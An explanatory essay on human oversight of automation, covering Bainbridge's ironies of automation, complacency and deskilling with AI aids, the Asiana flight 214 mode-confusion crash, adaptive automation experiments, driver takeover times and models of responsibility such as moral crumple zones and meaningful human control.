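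Taking over from an automatic system requires skills that watching it doesn't maintain. When an experienced operator moves a process to a new setting, she makes few adjustments and the output changes smoothly, whereas a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Fine timing deteriorates without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may control the process like a beginner when she takes over. She then has to correct her own mistakes as well as the original fault, and she can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the process or from her last adjustment. Since she takes over only when something is already wrong, she needs more skill than usual.

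She also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over from the automation at once can't do that. General knowledge of the plant is a longer-term problem, because people acquire and keep it by using it. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never have those skills.

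Monitoring the automation is also hard. In vigilance experiments, even highly motivated people couldn't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can do this instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. The automation may also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

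Operators also have trouble checking a computer that is used because it decides better than they do. They can't keep up with its decisions, and when they disagree with one, they have no good reason to trust their own judgment instead. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task.

Bainbridge acknowledges that manual operators notice odd behaviour in the quantities they are controlling, but may be just as bad as people monitoring an automated system at noticing changes in other quantities. The contrast with manual work may therefore be somewhat smaller than it seems. Bainbridge draws on other people's studies and doesn't estimate how often any of these problems occurs.

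Automation can also create work that nobody did before. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) cites a 1996 study by Cook and Woods of new technology for monitoring heart-bypass patients. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, technicians had to connect the cables, label every channel, zero the sensors, assign the channels to a particular window and display it. They did this before every operation, and staff came to call the result the "normal" screen. This work would not have been on a designer's list of what the team did before the technology arrived.

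Bainbridge thought designers could reduce many of these problems. Operators could control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator, and engineers could build automatic systems whose failures are obvious. But practice costs money, and the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because their operators rarely get to practise on the job. A hospital that counted the time its nurses saved with the acting pump, but not the time they needed to practise, would overestimate the benefit.

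### How the assumption distorts a safety estimate

Suppose the alerting pump misses 5% of dangerous episodes, and a nurse working without it misses 10%. If their misses were independent, she would miss 10% of the pump's 5%, so together they would miss 0.5%. But she may come to rely on the alerts and look at the patient less often when there are none. If she misses 60% of the episodes that the pump misses, together they miss 3% of all episodes, six times the estimate.

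| Who is watching | Episodes missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Nurse alone | 100 |
| Pump alone | 50 |
| Both, if the nurse misses 60% of what the pump misses | 30 |
| Both, if their misses are independent | 5 |

The nurse and pump together still do better than either alone, so the hospital may be right to buy the pump. The error is to apply the nurse's 10%, which comes from a ward without pumps, to a ward with them. A manager who expected only 5 missed episodes might decide that the ward needs fewer nurses.

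Reliance may not explain all of the difference, because some patients' breathing may be hard for both sensors and people to assess. Suppose that nurses who had never used the pump would miss 40% of the episodes it misses. The pair would then miss 2% even if the pump had not changed the nurse's behavior, and her reliance would account for only the remaining percentage point. Researchers could separate the two causes by showing the same episodes to nurses with and without the pump. The remedy depends on the cause, since training might reduce reliance, but only a different kind of sensor would help with the patients who are hard to assess.

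If the nurse misses 60% of the episodes that the pump misses, a pump that misses more than one episode in six would be worse than no pump.

### What happens when people and AI decide together

In the detection example, the nurse can only add to what the pump finds. A person who has the final say over a machine's advice can also overrule it when it is right. Suppose an AI system diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly and a doctor working alone diagnoses 80 correctly. When they work together, the doctor corrects 4 of the system's 10 mistakes. If she also wrongly overrules 3 of its 90 correct diagnoses, the pair gets 91 right, which is better than the system alone. If she wrongly overrules 6, the pair gets 88 right, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the system alone.

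A more accurate system would be harder for her to improve on. If it were right 95 times out of 100 and she still corrected 40% of its mistakes, she would fix 2, so her changes would help overall only if she spoiled no more than one correct answer. She would also see so few mistakes that she might stop looking for them.

This helps to explain how people and AI can disappoint when they work together. *The generative paradox* (Trifonov and Levit, 2026) cites the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone for the finding that such combinations don't consistently outperform their strongest member. If people and machines contributed their separate strengths, as a literal reading of the Fitts list suggests, we would expect the combination to win much more reliably. Still, a combination that does worse than the AI alone may do better than the person alone. A hospital that would never let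 AI diagnose patients alone should therefore compare the doctor using AI with the doctor working alone.

Studies from around 1980 had already suggested the same thing. Bainbridge describes one by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. In another, by Ephrath and Young, manual control was better for a single simple control task, while an autopilot was better in a complex cockpit simulator. In a third, by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots reported that using the autopilot changed how they planned. They planned in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but in more depth when the aircraft itself had an emergency. The researchers suggested that the autopilot freed the pilots to think about other things during the emergency.

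Working with a machine can also change people's judgment after they stop using it. Trifonov and Levit cite a 2025 study by Glickman and Sharot in which repeated exposure to biased AI could alter the judgments people later made on their own. If that happened in a hospital, a doctor asked for an independent second opinion might repeat the system's bias even with the system switched off.

### Loss of skill

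De Winter and Dodou point out that the 1951 report containing the Fitts list also warned that pilots who relied too much on the autopilot might become worse at flying by hand, and that those who routinely used automatic landing equipment might become worse at landing. In 1998, a panel of specialists gave a similar warning about air traffic controllers who rely on a computer's advice for resolving conflicts, and called for urgent research.

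Much of the recent evidence comes from education. In a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), which Trifonov and Levit summarise, learners with unrestricted access to generative AI did better at mathematics while using it but worse in the short term without it. A version with safeguards, designed with teachers' input, largely prevented the harm. Both groups had AI doing some of the work, but the result also depended on which steps the learners still had to do themselves, so a designer couldn't have predicted it just from knowing that AI was helping.

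Other studies give a mixed picture:

- In four experiments with 3,562 participants, working with generative AI improved people's professional output, but the gains didn't consistently last when they worked alone afterwards. They also reported more boredom and less motivation.
- Developers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with AI assistance were on average worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding bugs, according to a 2026 preprint by Shen and Tamkin.
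- A carefully designed AI tutor produced substantial learning gains in undergraduate physics.

None of these results shows that experts lose skills they already have. Trifonov and Levit distinguish between doing better with help but learning nothing, learning less than one otherwise would have, and losing an ability one used to have. Each needs a different comparison. The pilots in the 1951 warning were at risk of losing an ability. The mathematics learners may only have learned less than they would have without AI, which is closer to Bainbridge's concern about the next generation of operators. In the hospital, nurses who set doses for ten years before the acting pump arrived may need occasional practice, while new nurses may need to learn the skill on a ward without the pump.

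People may not realise that they need either. In two studies of logical reasoning with 698 participants, also cited by Trifonov and Levit, AI assistance made participants' answers more accurate, but they substantially overestimated how well they had done. A similarly overconfident nurse would be unlikely to ask for training.

Shukla and colleagues looked for such concerns among people who design websites and apps, analysing more than 120 articles and 62 Reddit threads. Many designers expected AI to save them time on routine work, though some worried about losing skills, and one complained that verifying the results cancelled out the time saved. These posts show that designers have noticed a new job, checking the machine's work, but they can't show whether anyone's skills have declined.

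### How much of this counts against the frameworks

The Fitts list is flawed as a rule for deciding what to automate because it compares people and machines one ability at a time and leaves out how handing over one function affects the others. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into a trap by making a list, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". By 1983, according to Bainbridge, several writers considered the approach insufficient. Yet a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions found that the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for allocating functions.

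De Winter and Dodou call the Fitts list an "adequate approximation" because designers mostly automate what machines do better than people. They also argue that theories about how people and machines complement each other are hard to test and don't help a designer decide whether to automate a particular function. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that a machine can take over a function without changing the rest of the work. A theory could correctly predict which functions designers will automate without predicting how automation will change the work left to people.

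The approximation that a machine can take over one function without changing the rest works best when the functions are largely independent. An infusion pump's motor pushes fluid more steadily than a nurse could, and the nurse can judge the patient's condition just as well without pushing it herself. The approximation works worst when people need to keep doing one function to stay able to do another, as when setting doses keeps the nurse informed about the patient.

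Critics have also made the Fitts report look cruder than it was. Its list credits people with the ability to improvise and use flexible procedures, yet Hollnagel and Dekker accuse human factors of treating people's variability as a defect. They argue that systems work only because people adapt to what designers failed to foresee. They also attribute to Fitts a remark that engineers had perfected machines but hardly tried to improve the worker. The remark is on page iv, which seems to be part of Viteles's foreword, and on the next page the foreword quotes a warning against relying exclusively on a "machine" model of human behaviour.

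The four-stage model is less vulnerable to this criticism than the list. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens acknowledged that automation changes what people do, and their design procedure includes checks for such changes. Someone who picks levels from a table without making those checks is misusing the model. The lumberjack effect contradicts the substitution myth because it predicts that automation changes how well people can do the task themselves.

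Part of the objection still applies to the levels, because they describe only the machine's share of the work. The acting pump stays at level 2 for analysis whether the nurse thinks about its diagnosis or accepts it without reading it. The rating also doesn't show how changing one of the four levels affects the nurse's other work, so the designer has to find that out by other means, even though the levels look as if they can be changed independently.

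Trifonov and Levit propose making one of those effects part of function allocation. They would treat the abilities people keep as an outcome of the allocation, and test people later without the machine's help. Designers would still decide who does what, but would no longer assume that the division of work leaves people unchanged. The proposal is for education and so far consists of a method and some testable predictions.

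### Removing people from the task altogether

Most of the problems Bainbridge describes arise because someone has to watch the machine and take over from it. Nobody has to do either if the machine can do the whole task and deal with its own failures. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown for processes that are simple and cheap to shut down. Some failures, such as those in certain nuclear reactors, develop within seconds, too fast for a person to help. Processes that can fail this quickly need a reliable automatic response, and Bainbridge says engineers shouldn't build them if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

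The argument against substitution can therefore support more automation. In an emergency, a Level 3 car depends on a driver who may have stopped watching the road, while a Level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop. If engineers can automate the response to emergencies too, that may be better than leaving only emergencies to the driver.

However, people who no longer take part in the task may still have to look after the machine. Bainbridge quotes Bibby and colleagues, who observed in a 1975 paper that even highly automated electric power networks need people to supervise, adjust, maintain, expand and improve them. Designers' mistakes, which Bainbridge names as a major source of operating problems, also remain, and with no operator present there may be nobody to catch them in time.

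If the nurse in the earlier example stopped watching altogether, the pump would miss 50 episodes out of 1,000 instead of the 30 that she and the pump miss together. The hospital would have to weigh the 20 that her unreliable watching catches against what she could do for other patients in the same time. The manufacturer could change the comparison by making the pump stop the infusion whenever it lost contact with its sensor. Nobody would then have to take over within seconds, though a nurse would still have to come before the patient was in serious pain.

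## What happens when the level changes during operation

So far, each imaginary pump has stayed at one level until it broke down. On a real ward, the level would change more often. A nurse might switch the acting pump to recommending while she assesses a patient herself. The pump might return control of the dose to her because its sensor has slipped. Or she might type in a dose by hand, which lowers the pump's level without her intending it because the pump stops adjusting the dose, and then overlook the small symbol that marks the change.

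If she still believes that the pump is adjusting the dose, she is mistaken about which mode it is in, an error researchers call mode confusion. She will watch the patient as little as she would if the pump were adjusting the dose, although the dose now depends entirely on her.

### How Asiana flight 214 lost its speed control

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 of the South Korean airline Asiana hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014). The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777. An instructor beside him was monitoring, and a third pilot was observing.

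A pilot can control an aircraft's speed with the engines or by raising and lowering the nose, and on the 777 a machine can do either. Three modes of the autothrottle, which controls engine power, matter here:

- In speed mode, it adjusts the power to keep the speed the pilots have chosen.
- In thrust mode, it sets the power for a climb or descent, and the autopilot controls the speed with the nose.
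- In hold mode, its motors are off, and the thrust levers stay wherever the pilot puts them.

Roger Cox, who worked on the investigation, explains in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that Boeing added hold mode so pilots could adjust the power without first disconnecting the autothrottle.

The times below come from passages of the official report that James Albright, a pilot, reprints on his own website.

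1. The aircraft came in too high. Five nautical miles from the runway, it was about 400 feet above the proper path. The crew had already set 3,000 feet as the altitude to climb to if they had to abandon the landing.
2. At 11:26:25.7, the flying pilot selected a mode called "flight level change" to descend faster. This mode makes for the altitude the crew has set, which was now above the aircraft. The autopilot raised the nose, and the autothrottle went into thrust mode and began to add power.
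3. Three seconds later he disconnected the autopilot, and he pulled the thrust levers back. At 11:26:33 the levers reached idle and the autothrottle changed to hold mode. The pilots' displays showed the word "HOLD", with a green box around it for ten seconds. None of the three noticed.
4. At 11:26:43, the instructor turned off the flying pilot's flight director, which shows a pilot how to fly the aircraft, but left his own on. If both had been off at the same moment, the autothrottle would have returned to speed mode.
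5. At 11:27:15, the aircraft was 500 feet up and had slowed to 137 knots, the correct approach speed. But the engines were idling and it was sinking too fast, so the crew should have abandoned the landing.
6. At 11:27:31, the speed was 122 knots. A warning chimed eight seconds later, and at about 11:27:43 the instructor pushed the levers forward. The aircraft hit the seawall at 11:27:50.

The next table places each function on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Functions that a machine performs and displays are at about level 7, those on which it only gives advice are at level 4, and those it leaves to the pilots are at level 1.

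| From | Nose up or down | Engine power | What controlled the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:21:49 | 7 | 1 (hold) | Autopilot, with the nose |
| 11:23:57 | 7 | 7 (speed) | Autothrottle |
| 11:26:25.7 | 7 | 7 (thrust) | Autopilot, with the nose |
| 11:26:28.8 | 4 | 7 (thrust), but the pilot was overriding it | Only the pilots |
| 11:26:33 | 4 | 1 (hold) | Only the pilots |
| 11:26:43 | 1 for the flying pilot, 4 for the instructor | 1 (hold) | Only the pilots |

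The autothrottle was in hold mode twice. The first time was harmless because the autopilot was controlling the speed, so the autothrottle's level alone didn't show whether any machine was protecting the speed. In the last row of the table, even the level of a single function differed between two people sitting side by side.

The pilot flying believed that the autothrottle would resume controlling the speed as soon as he let go of the levers, and that it would never let the aircraft get dangerously slow. The 777 had such a safeguard, but it didn't work in hold mode. According to Cox, it would otherwise have engaged at 8 knots below the reference landing speed, or 124 knots in this case. The aircraft slowed through 124 knots about 20 seconds before impact, and the investigators found that adding full power 11 seconds before impact would probably have avoided the seawall. The safeguard might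 therefore have saved the aircraft if it had been available.

Many other 777 pilots didn't know about this exception either. Cox blames an unclear manual and training slides that left it out, although one instructor had run into the problem and warned his students, including this pilot. Boeing replied that "numerous cues" had alerted the crew to the falling speed (AINonline, 2014).

The crew had cues that the speed was low but little reason to look for them. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports the investigators' estimate that the instructor didn't notice the low speed for about 17 seconds, and the flying pilot didn't notice it for at least 24. William Bramble, who studied the crew's performance for the NTSB, explained that people look where they expect something to need their attention, and these pilots thought the autothrottle was controlling the speed.

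Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible. Like the rigid hierarchies that other airlines had dropped, the policy was based on the assumption that pilots choose the level of automation, but this crew lost automatic speed control as a side effect of pulling back two levers.

One accident can't show how often this happens. The NTSB also blamed a badly managed descent, poor training and fatigue. The day was clear, and the crew could see the runway. Without the descent problem, the pilot would have had no reason to select the mode that started the sequence.

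### When the machine changes the level

Some designers change levels deliberately, to keep people from being either overloaded or bored. In adaptive automation, the machine makes the change. It needs a trigger, and designers have tried four kinds:

| Trigger | Example on the ward | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Another patient's alarm goes off | Ignores how the nurse is coping |
| Performance | The nurse has answered two alerts late | Acts only after something has gone wrong |
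| Physiological signs | Her pupils widen or her heart rhythm changes | The signals are noisy and differ between people |
| Model of the operator | A program adds up the demands of her current tasks | Knows only the tasks it has data on |

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, built a system of the last kind for the US Army. They consider it technically infeasible for now to turn raw physiological signals into reliable decisions, so they used a model as a stand-in. Army aviators did four tasks at once on a computer: tracking a moving target, answering radio calls, watching warning lights and managing fuel. The system worked in a loop:

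1. It recorded which tasks were active.
2. It looked up the workload for that combination. The researchers had calculated a score for each of 192 combinations in advance.
3. It compared the score with an upper threshold for overload and a lower one for underload.
4. Above the upper threshold, it picked the task whose automation would reduce the workload most. Below the lower one, it picked a task to give back.
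5. It made the change, or suggested it to the aviator, and started again.

The system needs two thresholds because each change it makes affects the workload it measures. Suppose there were a single threshold of 60, and automating the radio reduced the workload by 15 points. At a workload of 62, the system would automate the radio, and the workload would fall to 47. The system would then give the radio back, the workload would return to 62, and the cycle would repeat indefinitely. With an upper threshold of 60 and a lower one of 40, the system leaves the radio automated at 47. A lower threshold of 50 wouldn't prevent the cycle, because 47 is still below it. The gap between the thresholds has to be larger than the effect of one change, with some margin for random variation.

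Because of the gap between the thresholds, the radio may be automated or manual at a workload of 47, depending on whether the workload was more recently above 60 or below 40. An aviator therefore can't tell the level of automation from how busy she is, and has to check the display or remember the last change.

### When the person changes the level

In adaptable automation, the person decides when to change the level. The simplest design gives her a switch for each function, as in most cockpits. But she may not have time to set a dozen switches in an emergency, so some designers let her delegate by "playbook", an idea borrowed from team sports. Designers and users agree in advance on a set of named plays, each standing for a sequence of actions. The user calls a play and adds any restrictions she likes, and the machine works out the remaining details.

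For example, a nurse might call the play "first night after surgery", and the pump would then adjust the dose by itself within standard limits. If she were worried about a patient, she could add that the pump must ask before cutting the dose by more than a quarter, and must call her after a second cut within an hour. If she were in a hurry, she could just name the play. She sets the level of automation indirectly, by how much she specifies, and she can set different levels for small and large cuts.

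The playbook reduces the work of deciding, but someone still has to notice that a change is needed. The people who most need help may be too busy to ask for it. Adaptive automation spares them this work, but the changes may surprise them.

Suppose the pump asks the nurse for permission 40 times in a shift, and each request takes her three seconds, or two minutes in all. Suppose instead that the pump changes the level by itself. Thirty-nine of the changes take none of her time, but once she takes five minutes to realise that the pump has handed control of the dose back to her. The total time is longer, and one patient bears nearly all the risk. But a pump that always waits for an answer is useless if the nurse has fainted. Vogl and colleagues accept that a machine may have to act without consent when the person can't respond.

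### What the experiments found

*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) summarises an early experiment on adaptive automation by Kaber and Endsley (2004). The level of automation mattered most for how much work people got through on the main task, but adding adaptive periods improved how well they monitored a display as a second task. This is a benefit for attention, but it doesn't show that people took over better after a failure.

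Johnson also reports a meta-analysis of 35 studies published between 2000 and 2025. Changing the level during operation improved task performance by about 0.35 standard deviations, the handling of failures and related measures by 0.30, and trust by 0.40. It also reduced workload by 0.50. On the face of it, adaptive automation reduces the trade-off in the lumberjack effect.

These figures deserve little weight. The article doesn't list the 35 studies. It has only 22 references, several of which are reviews or books, and it cites two studies that are missing from the reference list. It gives Kaber and Endsley's 2004 experiment the title of their 1999 article. Johnson promises statistics on how much the studies differed but doesn't report them. The confidence intervals for performance, failures and workload all extend 0.25 either side of the estimate, which would be unlikely if different numbers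 of studies had measured each outcome.

Even if the figures are right, a designer can't use them to decide whether the machine or the person should change the level, because Johnson's averages include both kinds of study. She also accepted comparisons with manual work as well as with fixed automation, so some of the benefit may come from having automation at all rather than from varying it. Only two of the studies tested for lost skills by having people do the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference from fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline.

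A few experiments compared adaptive with adaptable control. Johnson reports that Sauer and colleagues found no clear advantage for either in performance on the main task when stress was low. Under high stress, people who controlled the level themselves worked more actively and felt more confident. When the machine changed the level because of poor performance, people sometimes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than when an event triggered the change or they made it themselves. A nurse might well feel criticised if a pump took over whenever she was slow. Johnson doesn't give the sizes of these effects, and people who feel more confident aren't necessarily safer.

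Vogl and colleagues had 24 aviators each work for ten minutes under four conditions. The system either changed the level itself or suggested a change and left the decision to the aviator. It also either showed or hid a panel with the estimated workload and the thresholds. The experimenters occasionally froze the screen and asked the aviators what was going on (comprehension) and what would happen next (projection).

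| Condition | Comprehension (0 to 1) | Projection (0 to 1) | Workload rating (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel hidden, system decides | .70 | .21 | 61.1 |
| Panel hidden, aviator decides | .85 | .36 | 61.8 |
| Panel shown, system decides | .57 | .72 | 62.2 |
| Panel shown, aviator decides | .82 | .54 | 59.9 |

Aviators understood the situation much better when they made the decisions, with or without the panel. The ratings show no sign that deciding was a burden. However, one of the comprehension questions was which tasks had been automated in the previous round. People remember their own decisions better than a machine's, so the advantage may be smaller for other knowledge. The aviators also couldn't overrule the system when it decided, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done with an automatic system they could switch off.

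The aviators also spent less time looking at automated tasks when they had made the decision themselves. Vogl and colleagues count this as a sign of trust. But they had designed the automation to score only about 80% on most tasks, so it could equally be a sign of complacency.

The results for the panel are harder to interpret. Vogl and colleagues conclude that showing it increased workload and made people worse at predicting what would happen, and they recommend hiding it by default. But in their table of averages, people predicted what would happen much better with the panel, and they also handled several tasks at once more efficiently. This experiment doesn't justify hiding information about the automation's state, particularly after an accident in which three pilots overlooked a change of mode.

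### How long drivers take to respond

At SAE Level 3, the driver taking over from the car is a planned change of level. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how long this takes. It measures the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate action, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake more than a tenth of the way.

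An earlier meta-analysis they cite found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but individual studies' averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 120 kilometres an hour, a car travels 91 metres in 2.72 seconds and 660 metres in 19.79. In records of 1,143 takeovers in four manufacturers' cars, the average was 1.14 seconds, so results from simulators may not apply directly to the road.

The average takeover time is a poor guide to how much time a car should allow, because a minority of drivers take far longer than the rest. In one experiment in the review, the median driver took 3.5 seconds and the slowest took 6.7. Researchers often allow seven seconds, which would have left the slowest driver 0.3 seconds to steer or brake after first touching the controls. If 1% of drivers need more time than the car allows, a fleet that makes 100,000 takeover requests a year will have 1,000 cases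 in which the driver doesn't take over in time.

The first action also doesn't show that the driver has understood the situation. Gold and colleagues, whom Liang and colleagues cite, found that drivers given seven seconds to take over still had low situation awareness. Recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. In the studies that Liang and colleagues could compare, the recommended time was six seconds longer than the average takeover time. They propose that cars predict how long each driver will need and add a buffer. If the request comes very early, however, drivers may take it for a false alarm.

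A Level 3 feature is therefore only as dependable as the car's ability to recognise, perhaps ten seconds ahead, that it is about to reach its limits. It may recognise the end of a motorway in time, but not a sensor that fails without warning or an obstacle it has misread. Measured takeover times also start from a request, so they are a best case for changes that nobody announces. The Asiana crew received no request, only a word on a display, and the engines idled for 70 seconds before anyone added power.

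### Whether a changing level rescues the framework

A defender of levels can answer that a level is a variable, like speed or altitude, and can change during a flight without becoming invalid. The table for flight 214 treats levels this way, giving each function a level at each moment. This is useful because it shows when the aircraft's speed was no longer under any automatic control. A manufacturer could also search a design for every sequence of commands that leads to that state without an alarm.

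Designers and researchers who use levels for prediction need a single rank for the whole system, which a series of levels doesn't provide. The levels are ordinal, so a pump that spends half its time at level 7 and half at level 1 can't be averaged to level 4. The share of time at each level isn't enough either. With one pump, the nurse might set the dose for ten minutes in every twenty. Another might run automatically all night and be set by nurses all day. Both are automatic half the time, but night nurses with the second pump would never practise setting the dose.

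Flight 214 poses a further problem for the lumberjack effect. After 11:26:33, engine power was at level 1, where people should know most about what is happening. But the crew knew less than they would have if they had never had an autothrottle, because they believed the level was 7 and paid attention accordingly. To predict their behaviour, a researcher would need to know the believed level as well as the actual one, and probably also how long it had been since they last controlled the speed by hand.

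Defenders could add both to the model, but it would then need data on the particular crew and minute. Jamieson and Skraaning saw the same drawback in Kaber's more detailed descriptions. The evidence better fits the other reading, that a level applies to one function at one moment. The Defense Science Board noted that Sheridan intended something close to this.

A single rank can still be adequate for a machine that changes level rarely and only when someone tells it to. Researchers can compare two such machines much as they did in the laboratory. But for the 777, a label such as "automatic speed control" would have been wrong in the same way the crew was.

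## Who is responsible at each level

Levels of automation describe who performs a function. According to EE World, Kaber acknowledged in 2018 the criticism that they don't identify who is responsible for the outcome. For example, the table for flight 214 shows when the aircraft lost automatic control of its speed, but not whether the pilots, the airline or Boeing should be held responsible for the crash.

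The driver of a Level 2 car has to watch the road, but that doesn't necessarily mean she is to blame when the car hits something. Suppose the car has kept to its motorway lane for forty minutes while she watches the road. Then, at 100 kilometres an hour, it suddenly steers towards a concrete barrier and hits it one second and 28 metres later. Drivers usually need longer than that to take over, so assume that she couldn't have prevented the crash.

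### Four kinds of responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, separate four kinds of responsibility:

- **Role responsibility** covers the duties that go with a position. The driver had to watch the road and step in when necessary.
- **Causal responsibility** is how much a person's actions contributed to what happened. Hers contributed almost nothing, because nothing she could do in one second would have made a difference.
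- **Moral responsibility** is whether she deserves blame. Philosophers usually require that she knew, or should have known, what was happening and had some control over it.
- **Legal responsibility**, or liability, is whether a court can punish her or make her pay.

An SAE level defines only the driver's role. If the driver had been reading a message when the car swerved, she would have neglected that role, but the crash would have happened anyway. She might deserve blame for risking other people's lives, but not for causing this collision.

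Douer and Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, give several reasons why someone's role can demand more than she can influence. She may lack the authority to do what the role demands, like a nurse who is responsible for the dose on a pump that only the pharmacy can adjust. She may have the authority but be unable to follow what the machine is doing. Or most outcomes may depend on chance, whatever she does.

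### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can do harm for which nobody is responsible. He reasoned that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can know and control what it will do. The makers of a learning machine don't fix all its behaviour in advance, and its operator can't predict it. If neither has enough control, it is unjust to blame them, which leaves what Matthias called a responsibility gap.

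The motorway crash seems to fit. The driver couldn't stop the swerve, and if engineers trained the steering software on recordings of other drivers, nobody chose it or could have predicted when it would happen.

But a company can foresee that errors will happen without foreseeing any particular one. Suppose its tests show one dangerous swerve for every 10 million kilometres, and its customers drive a billion kilometres a year. It should expect about 100 swerves a year, and it knows that drivers won't be able to correct some of them. The company can be morally responsible for selling the system despite this known risk, even though no engineer could have predicted the crash at this barrier. The argument for a responsibility gap is more convincing where everyone took reasonable care and the machine learned the behaviour after the sale. Even then, a law can require the manufacturer to pay without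 anyone being found at fault.

Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap depends on how far people can foresee and control the machine. The level of automation doesn't measure this, so a higher level doesn't necessarily widen the gap. A Level 4 shuttle that follows fixed rules on an enclosed track is quite predictable, so its maker can answer for what it does. A Level 2 car with learned steering may be much harder to predict.

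### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries more that the wrong person will take the blame for a failure than that nobody will. She calls a person a "moral crumple zone" if they are blamed for a failure they had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside, this person protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

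In the motorway case, the manufacturer could truthfully say that the driver had agreed to supervise the car and that its records show no attempt to steer away. An investigator who considered only those facts would blame her for not doing something impossible. The car's level of automation would seem to support that conclusion, since at Level 2 the driver is responsible for responding to the road.

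Responsibility is seldom clear in real cases. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly predicted her path. Vasquez had been looking away from the road, and the NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. The case therefore only partly resembles a moral crumple zone, in which a person is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over.

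Vasquez therefore had real control and didn't use it, unlike the driver at the barrier. Elish's idea still helps explain what is troubling about the case, because a person can deserve some blame and also absorb other people's share. To show that this happened, a critic has to establish what the organisation did wrong and how much the person could have done, not just that the operator was blamed.

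### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried in 2018 to say what people need in order to remain responsible for an automated system. The phrase they used, meaningful human control, comes from debates about autonomous weapons. Their account has two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
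- **Tracing:** it must be possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and appreciates his or her own responsibility for it.

Heikoop and Hagenzieker describe tracing more loosely, as the ability to trace how a system reached a decision. A complete computer log of the swerve would fit their description, but it would meet the original condition only if it led to a suitable person.

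Everyone involved had a reason to keep the car away from the barrier, but for one second the steering didn't respond to that reason. The tracking condition is more useful as a test of the whole design than of a single lapse, because failing it over one lapse would show only that the machine had malfunctioned. Testing the design means checking whether the car can recognise barriers in the places where the company lets people use it, and whether it hands over early enough for a driver's reasons to affect what happens.

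Tracing may lead to someone other than the driver. If she couldn't have learned from the manual or the advertising that the car might swerve, she didn't understand its abilities well enough, but an engineer who knew about the fault and approved the release did understand them. On this account, a person can have meaningful control without sitting at the wheel, so a Level 4 taxi might be under better human control than a Level 2 car with an attentive driver.

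Neither condition has an agreed threshold, so two investigators could disagree about how well the engineer had to understand the system or how many situations it had to handle. The account is more useful for deciding what a company should arrange before a crash than for dividing the blame afterwards.

### Measuring the person's share

Douer and Meyer propose a number for causal responsibility. They build on the four stages of automation and ask how much of the final action someone could predict by knowing everything the machine did:

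Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*₁ … *Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) / *H*(*Z*)

*Z* is the action that the person and machine finally take. The *Y*s are the machine's readings, its analysis and the action it selected. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, which is 0 if the action is always the same and 1 if there are two equally likely actions. It equals −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the possible actions, where *p* is each action's probability. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains about the action once we know what the machine did.

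The person's share is therefore the fraction of the uncertainty about the action that the machine's behaviour doesn't remove. It is 0 if the machine fully determines the action and 1 if the machine has no effect on it. For a machine that makes a recommendation and leaves the final decision to a person, the formula reduces to *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*), where *Y* is the recommendation.

Suppose a pump checks a patient 1,000 times and proposes cutting the dose 200 times. The nurse can veto any cut but can't start one, and she vetoes 4, or 2% of the proposals. When the pump proposes nothing, we know there will be no cut. When it proposes one, a 2% chance of a veto leaves 0.141 bits of uncertainty. The average over all the checks is 0.2 × 0.141, or 0.028 bits. The pump makes 196 cuts, which gives *H*(*Z*) = 0.714 bits. The nurse's share is 0.028/0.714, or about 4%, even though she could have vetoed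 every cut.

| Proposed cuts that the nurse vetoes | Her share |
|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0% |
| 4 of 200 | 4% |
| 40 of 200 | 23% |
| 100 of 200 | 43% |

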